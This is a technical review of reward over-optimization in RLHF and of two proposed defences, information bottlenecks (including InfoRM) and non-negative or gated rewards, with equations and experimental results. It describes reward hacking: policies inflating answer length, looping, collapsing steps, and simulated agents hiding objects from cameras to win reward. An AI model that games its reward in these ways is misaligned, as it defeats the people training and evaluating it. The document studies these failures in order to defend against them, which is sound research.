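# Information bottlenecks and non-negative rewards as defences against reward over-optimization

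## Why policies exploit learned rewards, and how a defence is tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. No one can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model (the policy) to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

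A reward model only approximates human judgement. At first, training a policy to raise its reward score improves the answers. After enough training, the score keeps rising but the answers get worse, because the policy has drifted towards responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, or reward hacking.

Two families of defence change the reward. One puts an information bottleneck inside the reward model, so that the model keeps little beyond what predicts preferences. The other builds the reward from non-negative parts or maps the score into a bounded non-negative range. Whether either works depends on how policies exploit the reward and on what people measure to show that the exploitation has stopped.

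### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers to produce a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and annotators mark the better one in each pair. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that gives a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y.

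The standard way to turn such scores into a prediction about people is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. If two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is σ(1), about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred that answer and 1.31 if not. Widening the gap to 3 reduces the loss on a correct prediction to 0.05, so training keeps widening the gaps on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly.

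The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the result unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of −2 from an ordinary reward model therefore doesn't mean the answer is bad, and zero is not a neutral point. Any method that relies on the sign of a reward must itself give that sign a meaning.

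Once the reward model is fixed, there are two common ways to optimize against it. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the SFT model, scores them all and keeps the top one, with no further training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the policy's weights are adjusted in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely.

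To say how far either method has gone, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. This is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of the log of how much more likely each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Best-of-n has a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 that gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this is an upper bound on the distance, though papers often plot it as the distance itself. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats, so reaching large distances takes a lot of compute. Coste, Anwar and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU-hours.

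### The gold-reward experiment

It is hard to find where a policy's answers start getting worse when only paid annotators can judge them reliably. To avoid the cost of annotators, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true, or gold, reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller model's score is the proxy reward. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

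The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score carried on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, no better than the SFT model, at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then falls more gently. It can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite, as the authors acknowledge. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards tested its prediction up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still fitted.

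Larger proxy reward models reached higher peak gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of size came from a smaller β. The gold score still fell after its peak, even with larger proxies. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization and barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

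One of their prompts is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 samples by proxy score is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the clean rise and fall in gold score appears only in the average over many prompts.

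If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero, the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score instead of levelling off or falling. Responses with a proxy score of c would have an expected gold score of c times Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which is half the proxy score when the variances are equal. A fall requires a different kind of noise, such as heavy-tailed errors, or a proxy whose relation to quality breaks down on responses unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to that breakdown.

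This experiment used models from the GPT-3 era, so its numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts for current systems, but later work has reused its design. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the same rise and fall in the gold score with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model from another model family.

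### Length as the standard example

When a reward model fails outside its training data, the cause usually lies in how it fit that data. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the term reward misgeneralization for when a reward model fits its comparisons through spurious features, properties that correlate with preferred answers but are not what people value. Many scoring rules can fit the same comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not favour the one people had in mind.

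Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and PPO policies on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). To separate the effect of length from that of other changes, they grouped responses into 20-token length buckets and measured how much of PPO's reward gain remained among responses in the same bucket.

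| Measured by Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

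On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance. The reward model amplified that slight preference into a correlation of 0.72 between reward and length. PPO then made answers more than twice as long, and almost all of the reward gain came from length. Stack's results look better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that the predicted reward gap stayed near zero on most pairs. The pairs with large gaps were mostly ones where length alone predicted the preferred answer, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually given the longer response the higher score.

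A longer answer may well contain more information, so a rule that rewards length is roughly right between 50 and 150 tokens. But the same rule still rewards length at 500 tokens, where it no longer holds, and nothing stops the policy from writing answers that long.

### The usual defences

**The policy KL penalty** subtracts from a response's reward λ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the SFT model. With λ = 0.2, a response that has become ten times as likely loses 0.46 in reward. The penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model but doesn't correct errors in the reward model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping, in that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

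**Ensembles** score each response with several reward models and combine the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues found that with five reward models and either of the last two rules, over-optimization vanished in best-of-n sampling, and PPO needed only a small additional KL penalty (λ = 0.01, against 0.2 for a single reward model). Eisenstein and colleagues, working with real human preferences, found ensembles less effective. The share of assistant answers in list form rose from about 8% in the data to roughly 50% under an ensemble, because its reward models all scored lists higher.

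**Weight averaging** trains several reward models from the same pretrained start and averages their parameters into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified analysis in which a feature learned by a fraction p of the runs counts in proportion to p in an ensemble and to p² in the weight average, so averaging weights reduces the influence of quirks of single runs more than an ensemble does. If every run learns a feature, as may well happen with length, then p = 1 and neither method reduces its influence. In the paper's summarization tests, averaging more models raised the reward and delayed its collapse but did not prevent it.

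Later work mostly builds on these ideas. The overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) also covers reward models made of several specialized sub-networks, which generally take more compute to run. It notes that a method built on a single reward model can still inherit systematic biases.

### Four kinds of evidence

A paper that proposes a defence can support it in four ways, which differ a good deal in what they can show.

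Gold-reward curves are the most direct test of over-optimization, because they track the score throughout training and show where it turns down, if it does. A curve that never turns down is evidence against over-optimization only up to the distance tested. The gold model is also a neural network, and it may miss the same errors as the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues had this problem with a large evaluator that they had fine-tuned on the same preference data as their reward models. When they also used a separate language model to compare the responses, they found more reward hacking than the fine-tuned evaluator had detected.

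**Win rates from a model judge** come from showing a strong language model two responses and asking which is better. They don't require a gold model, so they can be used on realistic tasks, and Miao and colleagues report comparisons judged by GPT-4 alongside their gold-reward simulation. But a win rate doesn't show why one side won. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on hitting a target length, then ran PPO. Against the SFT model, the length-only policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of simulated comparisons on the three datasets, while policies trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judge wasn't just picking the longer response, since choosing the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT gave longer text than the length-only policy but won only 48% of comparisons.

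The choice of judge also matters. In the headline result for weight averaging, the policy had a 79.4% win rate over one trained with a single reward model, but the judge was the same prompted model that Ramé and colleagues used to label the training comparisons. The win rate is therefore similar to a gold reward, and is weak evidence of which responses people would prefer.

**Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks** is the share of held-out pairs that a reward model ranks the way the annotators did. It is easy to measure and compare across papers, and a reward model that does badly on it is probably no good. But better accuracy does not by itself show resistance to optimization. If a reward model wildly overrates one response in 10,000 and ranks all the others correctly, the flaw will hardly affect its accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary pairs. Best-of-16 sampling will draw such a response on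 about 0.2% of prompts, but best-of-12,500 will draw one on about 71%, and will choose it whenever it appears.

Experiments support this. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, differing only in their random seeds. On the summarization and dialogue tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different candidates first out of 16 more than half the time. In one best-of-n test by Ramé and colleagues, the second most accurate reward model gave better results than the most accurate one, even though the researchers had measured accuracy on summaries from policies outside the training data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the wider literature: high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee a well-aligned policy.

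Gao and colleagues, however, found weak support at n = 1,000 for their hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. But most of their data points are averages over several seeds, which would hide the variation between seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Validation loss may therefore be a fair guide to how a type of reward model performs on average, but a poor guide to whether a particular reward model will be robust.

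**Human comparison** is the only test that measures whether people prefer a policy's outputs. It is slow and expensive, so few people run it at every stage of training. It is also noisy. Ramé and colleagues cite 72.6% agreement between the annotators for InstructGPT, so establishing a small difference between two policies takes many comparisons. What fools a reward model can also fool annotators. Gao and colleagues recall an early experiment in learning from human feedback in which a robotic hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

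## Early uses of bottlenecks and reward signs in imitation learning

Both ideas appeared in imitation learning work on simulated robots before researchers applied either defence to language models. In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert because nobody has written down a reward for it.

### A classifier as the learned reward

Much of this work builds on GAIL, the method from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). GAIL trains two networks, the agent's policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator takes a state of the simulation and outputs D, the estimated probability that the state came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is an increasing function of D, so the agent earns more by reaching states that resemble the expert's.

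Papers in this area use several such functions:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), the usual GAIL form | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

The discriminator plays the same role as a reward model in RLHF, but it keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour, whereas RLHF developers usually fix the reward model before they train the policy. If the discriminator overrates an unusual state, the agent visits it, those visits enter the training data as agent behaviour, and the state's score falls.

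The usual problem in GAIL is therefore the opposite of over-optimization. The discriminator becomes so accurate that it gives a low reward to everything the agent does. At D = 0.001 the GAIL reward is 0.001, and at D = 0.01 it is 0.010, so a state that looks ten times as expert-like receives almost no extra reward. Once the agent is competent, the discriminator may also start to distinguish it from the expert by irrelevant details such as lighting, which is another form of the spurious-feature problem.

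### The Variational Discriminator Bottleneck

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited how much the discriminator could know about each state. An encoder turns a state s into a Gaussian distribution over a vector z with 128 components, and the discriminator classifies a random draw from that distribution. Training solves

minimize E_expert[−log D(z)] + E_agent[−log(1 − D(z))], subject to E[KL(E(z|s) ‖ r(z))] ≤ I_c

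Here E(z|s) is the encoder's distribution, r(z) is a fixed standard Gaussian, and the average in the constraint is over equal numbers of expert and agent states. This latent KL term compares internal codes with a fixed distribution and does not measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point. The term is an upper bound on the information z carries about s. An encoder that outputs the standard Gaussian for every state has a latent KL of zero, and its codes cannot be used to tell states apart.

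Peng and colleagues set the cap I_c to 0.5 for all their motion tasks. They reason that telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit of information, so any cap below one bit forces some mistakes. One bit is 0.69 nats, so a cap of 0.5 is below one bit whether it is measured in bits or nats.

A one-dimensional example shows how the cap affects the reward. Suppose the encoder gives expert states a mean code of +1 and agent states a mean code of −1, both with a variance of 1. Each code then has a KL of 0.5 nats, which just meets the cap. The two distributions overlap, so even the best discriminator, D(z) = σ(2z), misclassifies about 16% of draws. A typical agent state has a reward of −log(1 − σ(−2)), or 0.13. The reward rises to 0.18 a tenth of the way towards the expert's code and 0.69 halfway, so the agent is rewarded for partial improvement. Without the cap, the encoder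 could place the means at +10 and −10, and the reward would be practically zero for every state on the agent's side that isn't close to the midpoint.

To enforce the cap, the method adds β times (latent KL − I_c) to the discriminator's loss and adjusts the multiplier β after every training step:

β ← max(0, β + α(latent KL − I_c))

β grows when the latent KL is above the cap, increasing the pressure to compress, and shrinks, possibly to zero, when the latent KL is below it. The step size α was 0.00001, so a thousand steps at a latent KL of 0.6 would raise β by only 0.001. In the video experiment described below, Peng and colleagues also tried fixed values of β. Small values performed the same as plain GAIL, while large values sped up early learning but led to a worse final result. The adaptive version did best overall.

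The main experiment trained a simulated humanoid to copy a single motion-capture clip of each skill. The error is the average difference in joint rotation from the clip, in radians. Each method was run with three random seeds.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with noise in the last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
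| GAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck with a gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck roughly halved GAIL's error on the backflip and cartwheel and cut it by about two-thirds on the dance and spinkick. Running was easy for every method. A gradient penalty alone, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply with its input, did marginally better there than the bottleneck, but by less than the variation between seeds. Hidden-layer noise without a cap helped much less than the bottleneck, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the network learning codes that make the noise negligible.

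In another experiment, the agent had only a 64-by-64-pixel video of a running character to learn from. The policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run, but policies trained with GAIL or with a reward for pixel-by-pixel similarity to the video did not.

In all of these runs the discriminator kept learning alongside the agent, so they don't show whether a bottleneck makes a fixed reward safer to optimize. Peng and colleagues came closer to testing this when they learned a reward from an expert in one maze, then used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. In the harder, S-shaped maze, the expert's return was 153.2. Policies trained on a reward learned without the bottleneck got −0.2, those with it got 74.0, and those with both the bottleneck and a gradient penalty got 156.5. But a version that kept the noisy encoder and dropped the cap got 62.3, and the standard deviations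 were above 30 over five runs, so the cap's contribution in this maze is unclear. The cap made a clearer difference in the simpler maze (−10.0 with it and −25.5 without), though a gradient penalty alone reached −9.1 there. These results are some evidence that a compressed reward transfers better to a new environment, but they come from two small mazes.

### How the sign of a reward changes the length of an episode

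All the reward functions in the first table increase with D, so they rank any two states the same way. But they give the agent different incentives to prolong or end an episode, because the agent adds up rewards over the whole episode and usually gets zero after it ends. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how much this matters in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

If an agent receives a reward of +0.5 per step, a 10-step episode earns 5 and a 100-step episode earns 50, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, whatever it does in the meantime. Subtracting 1 from every step's reward changes the totals to −5 and −50, so the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as it can. The subtraction reverses the agent's preference between the two episodes, even though it doesn't change how individual steps compare. In general, adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c times the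 number of steps to the total, and the agent's behaviour determines the number of steps.

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the reward fails even with the best possible discriminator. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The discriminator gives D = 0 to the backward step, which the expert never takes, D = 1/2 to the step from 1 to 2, and D = 2/3 to the step into the goal. With a reward of −log(1 − D), using natural logarithms, those steps earn 0, 0.69 and 1.10. With the usual discount of 0.99 a step, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The loop earns more because the lowest possible reward is zero, so the backward step carries no penalty and lets the agent collect the 0.69 reward a second time.

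The same bias can make a poor reward look good. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action. The agent then received a reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed up, and no information from the demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy trained to copy the expert's actions. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

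They fix this by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters after the last step and never leaves. The discriminator is trained on absorbing states from both expert and agent episodes, and learns a reward for them instead of leaving it at zero. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step, including the endless steps in the absorbing state, then no longer favours short or long episodes. Every episode gains the same total, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount, or 100c at γ = 0.99. With this change the arm learned both tasks.

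Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested this on a much larger scale, training more than 500,000 agents. On tasks where longer episodes went with better behaviour, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives when the absorbing state was missing, but the advantage disappeared when it was present. They conclude that reward bias, rather than imitation, had driven much of the learning. Peng and colleagues also used the always-positive form, but their GAIL baseline has the same architecture without the bottleneck, so the reward's sign is unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods.

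### When a shift changes nothing

A reward model for language usually gives one score to a whole response. Writing more doesn't let the policy collect that score twice, so a constant adds the same amount to every possible response. That constant drops out of the Bradley-Terry gap between two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training policies directly from comparisons, proves that it also cancels in the policy that reinforcement learning aims for. With a policy KL penalty of weight λ, the best possible policy is

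π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x), the constant for prompt x, to every reward multiplies the numerator by exp(c(x)/λ). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and the two cancel. For example, suppose the SFT model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 2 and 1, and λ is 1. The best policy picks them 73% and 27% of the time. With rewards of −8 and −9 it does exactly the same. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected too, since the top response stays on top.

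When each response gets a single score, the sign of that score does not protect against over-optimization. If a reward model's lowest possible score is −8, adding 8 makes every reward non-negative but leaves the best policy unchanged. A response that the model overrated by 3 points relative to the others is still overrated by 3 points. If a non-negative reward does resist over-optimization, something else must be changing the gaps between responses' scores, such as a ceiling on the score or a restriction on how the model computes it.

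A constant added to the reward cancels out only if every response gets it, and in real training code some responses may not. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarization, describes a common rule that gives a fixed reward of −1 to any response that reaches the length limit without an end marker. In that paper, one ordinary SFT summary scored −3.4, and a PPO summary of the same post scored 2.9. If a reward model scored most finished summaries around −3.4, a policy would get a higher reward by never finishing. Adding 5 to the model's scores but not to the −1 would make finishing earn the higher reward.

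The proof also concerns the best possible policy, which actual training may not reach. Adding a large constant to the rewards can make the training signal noisier. Many implementations therefore use whitening, which rescales rewards or quantities derived from them to have zero mean and unit variance (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Subtracting the mean removes any constant that all the rewards share.

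The episode-length problem recurs when a response earns several rewards. A language model ends its own episode by producing an end marker, so the policy determines the length, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. Some methods for training reasoning reward each step of a solution and add up the rewards, so a policy can earn more by repeating steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) proposes two corrections. Its Clip method subtracts a threshold from each step's reward and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can't add to the total. Its Delta method replaces each step's reward with the difference between it and the next one. The intermediate rewards cancel in the sum, so the total from any step onwards doesn't depend on how many steps follow.

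A bias against steps also causes problems. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a training run in which the baseline subtracted from the step rewards penalized responses with more steps. The policy learned to put its whole answer into a single step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps separately.

### A non-negative loss and a gated reward

"Non-negative" can describe several parts of a learned reward. A non-negative reward is a final score that can't fall below zero. A non-negative factor is a feature inside the reward model that can only add to the score, as in the Bayesian non-negative reward model. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied non-negativity to the estimated loss that trains the discriminator.

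They started from a flaw in GAIL. Its discriminator treats everything the agent does as a negative example, even after the agent has learned the task and many of its attempts succeed. Xu and Denil treated the agent's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, with the expert's demonstrations as known successes. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture, and let L₀ be the average loss from calling a set of states failures, −log(1 − D). The loss on the agent's failures, which nobody has labelled, then follows from quantities that the researchers can measure:

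(1 − η) · L₀(failures) = L₀(agent) − η · L₀(expert)

The estimate on the right can be negative, even though the left side is an average of losses that are never negative. Suppose an overfitted discriminator gives D = 0.95 to the expert states in its training data and D = 0.10 to everything the agent does. With η = 0.5, the estimate is 0.11 − 1.50 = −1.39, and minimizing it further would make the overfitting worse. Xu and Denil used an existing correction that keeps this estimate from falling below a limit set at zero or slightly lower.

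On a simulated task of lifting an object, the agent trained with the corrected discriminator came close to expert performance and beat GAIL. On a harder stacking task, it fell short of the best possible performance but still beat GAIL by a wide margin. A later comparison by Orsini and colleagues was less favourable. It tested seven ways of regularizing a discriminator, not including the information bottleneck, and the positive-unlabelled loss did best only on the two tasks with human demonstrations. On the other tasks, spectral normalization, a standard method, was the best or close to it.

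Xu and Denil's second use of the same loss is closer to RLHF. They trained a reward model on camera images with known rewards and then had an agent optimize it. To stop the agent from exploiting the reward model's errors, they trained a separate discriminator to recognize states where the model was reliable, with the images with known rewards as positive examples and the agent's experience as unlabelled data. The agent received the predicted reward where the discriminator's output was above 0.5 and zero elsewhere.

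This gate needs non-negative rewards. If ordinary states earned −2, setting unfamiliar ones to zero would give them the highest reward. Adding a constant to the other rewards can also change which states the agent prefers, because unfamiliar states still get zero.

Without the gate, agents exploited the reward model in several ways. The simulated walker held a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the agent dropped the object and still got a high predicted reward, because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, it hid all the objects from the camera. In the examples Xu and Denil show, the gated reward fell to zero once the walker stopped or the gripper left the camera's view, and it detected the blocked view in the stacking task.

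The learning curves, averaged over five runs, agree with these examples. On the walking task, an ensemble that used the lowest of its models' reward predictions did better than a single reward model at first and then got worse, because none of its models was reliable on the new states. Coste and colleagues later used the same minimum rule for language models. On the lifting task, only the gate with the non-negative loss matched training on the true reward. A gate that treated all agent experience as unreliable did no better there than the plain reward model, because it suppressed correct rewards.

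The method depends on η, which nobody knows in advance and which should rise as the agent improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose it by trial, and 0.5 worked best in the lifting task. When they varied η in their imitation experiments on the same task, the discriminator classified nearly everything as a failure at low values and as a success at high ones. They could choose the best setting because the simulator supplied the true reward, which RLHF developers don't have.

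## InfoRM: an information bottleneck inside the reward model

In 2024 Miao and colleagues applied the information bottleneck to RLHF with InfoRM, a reward model that reduces each response to a short, noisy code and computes the score from that code alone. InfoRM resembles Peng and colleagues' discriminator bottleneck, except that the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

### Mutual information and relevance

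The mutual information I(A;B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))]

The mutual information between A and B is zero when they are independent. For example, when a comparison shows two responses in random order, each is equally likely to be preferred before anyone reads them, so the label has log 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty. A signal that agrees with the label 80% of the time reduces this to 0.50 nats, so it carries 0.19 nats about the label. Length carries only 0.035 nats on RLCD and 0.0065 on WebGPT, based on how often the longer response won in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues.

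Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used mutual information to define which parts of a signal are relevant. The standard theory of lossy compression requires a distortion function, a measure of how bad each error is, and choosing one amounts to deciding in advance which features count. They let a second variable decide. For recorded speech, that variable could be the transcript, in which case a good summary keeps whatever predicts the words. If it were the speaker's identity, the summary would have to keep the voice. For an input X, a relevance variable Y and a code T computed from X, the best code minimizes

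I(T;X) − βI(T;Y)

At β = 0 every input gets the same code, and as β grows the code keeps more detail. The same setup applies to preferences, where X is the responses and Y is the annotator's choice.

Tishby and colleagues derived equations for the best code and an algorithm for solving them, but both require the joint distribution of X and Y. Before neural versions appeared, people could compute the quantities only in special cases, such as when all the variables were discrete or all were jointly Gaussian, and text passing through a language model fits neither of these cases.

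### A version that neural networks can train on

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both mutual information terms with bounds that a network can estimate from samples. They also reversed the objective to maximize I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X), where Z is the code. A larger β therefore means more compression, and InfoRM uses the same convention.

The first bound deals with I(Z;Y). Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each label given the code, which nobody knows, so a decoder network q(y|z) takes its place. No decoder can beat the true probabilities on average, which gives

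I(Z;Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty in the labels themselves, and training can't change it. Raising this bound is therefore just ordinary training to predict the label.

The second bound deals with I(Z;X), which depends on how the codes are distributed over all possible inputs. Alemi and colleagues substituted a fixed distribution r(z), a standard Gaussian:

I(Z;X) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

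The encoder p(z|x) outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the code z. Sampling z directly would normally block the gradients that training needs, so InfoRM draws ε from a standard Gaussian and computes z = mean + standard deviation × ε. All the randomness is then in ε, so gradients can pass through the mean and standard deviation.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the bottleneck reduced test error from 1.38% to 1.13%, a small gain given that another group had already reached 1.17% with a different regularizer. When β was above about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code no longer held enough information to distinguish the ten digits. When β was very small, the network shrank its own noise towards zero and overfitted. In the best range, between 0.001 and 0.01, the latent KL was on the order of 10 to 100 bits, well above the 3.3 bits needed to identify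 one of ten digits.

The bottleneck also made the networks more resistant to adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads each image over a range of codes, so small, idiosyncratic changes have trouble getting through. This is some reason to hope for protection against reward over-optimization, since PPO also searches for inputs that a network misjudges. But a policy can rewrite the whole response, and noise that hides a few altered pixels may not hide such a large change.

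### InfoRM's objective, step by step

Let X now be the text that the reward model reads (prompt and response together), S its code and Y the label that records which response won. Miao and colleagues start from

maximize I(S;Y) − βI(X;S|Y)

The first term is what the code reveals about preferences. The second is what the code reveals about the text beyond what the label already accounts for. The encoder sees the text but not the label, and under that condition Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gives the identity

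I(X;S|Y) = I(X;S) − I(S;Y)

Since I(S;Y) is never negative, I(X;S) is at least as large as I(X;S|Y). Putting it in the second term gives a lower bound on the objective:

I(S;Y) − βI(X;S|Y) ≥ I(S;Y) − βI(X;S)

The right-hand side is the plain information bottleneck, so both variational bounds apply. The decoder is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to two rewards. With one random draw per response, the loss for a pair with winner w and loser l is

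loss = −log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) + β[KL(p(S|x_w) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(S|x_l) ‖ N(0, I))]

where s = mean(x) + standard deviation(x) × ε for each response, with a separate ε for each, and g is a small network that turns a code into a reward.

InfoRM's training loss adds the latent KL term to the ordinary reward-model loss. In the default configuration, a linear layer on top of the language model produces 128 means and 128 standard deviations. These define a 128-dimensional latent, from which g computes the reward. A standard reward model computes the score directly from the language model's last layer. InfoRM is still a single network, so scoring a response takes hardly any more compute.

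Where Peng and colleagues adjusted β to meet a cap, InfoRM fixes β in advance and lets the latent KL settle wherever it settles.

### What the latent KL term charges for

The lower bound penalizes all information about the text, whereas the original objective penalized only the information irrelevant to preferences. It therefore also penalizes useful information. One more nat about the label adds 1 to the first term, but it is also a nat about the text, so it adds β to the penalty. Fischer makes the same criticism of the plain information bottleneck in general.

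By itself, penalizing useful information does little harm, because it is equivalent to a slightly stricter setting of the original objective. Substituting the identity into that objective gives (1 + β)I(S;Y) − βI(X;S), which is the plain bottleneck with a weight of β/(1 + β), or 0.091 for β = 0.1.

Noisy labels are a bigger problem, and they affect both versions. Suppose every pair has a right answer, but 25% of the labels are flipped. A code that records only which response is better contains 0.69 nats about the pair but only 0.13 about the labels. Even the conditional version treats the other 0.56 nats as irrelevant. Fischer notes that a code can avoid excess information only if the input fully determines the label, which isn't true of human preferences. Under the plain objective, the code's information about the labels outweighs the penalty only when β is below 0.13/0.69, or about 0.19.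 With clean labels, it would do so at any β below 1.

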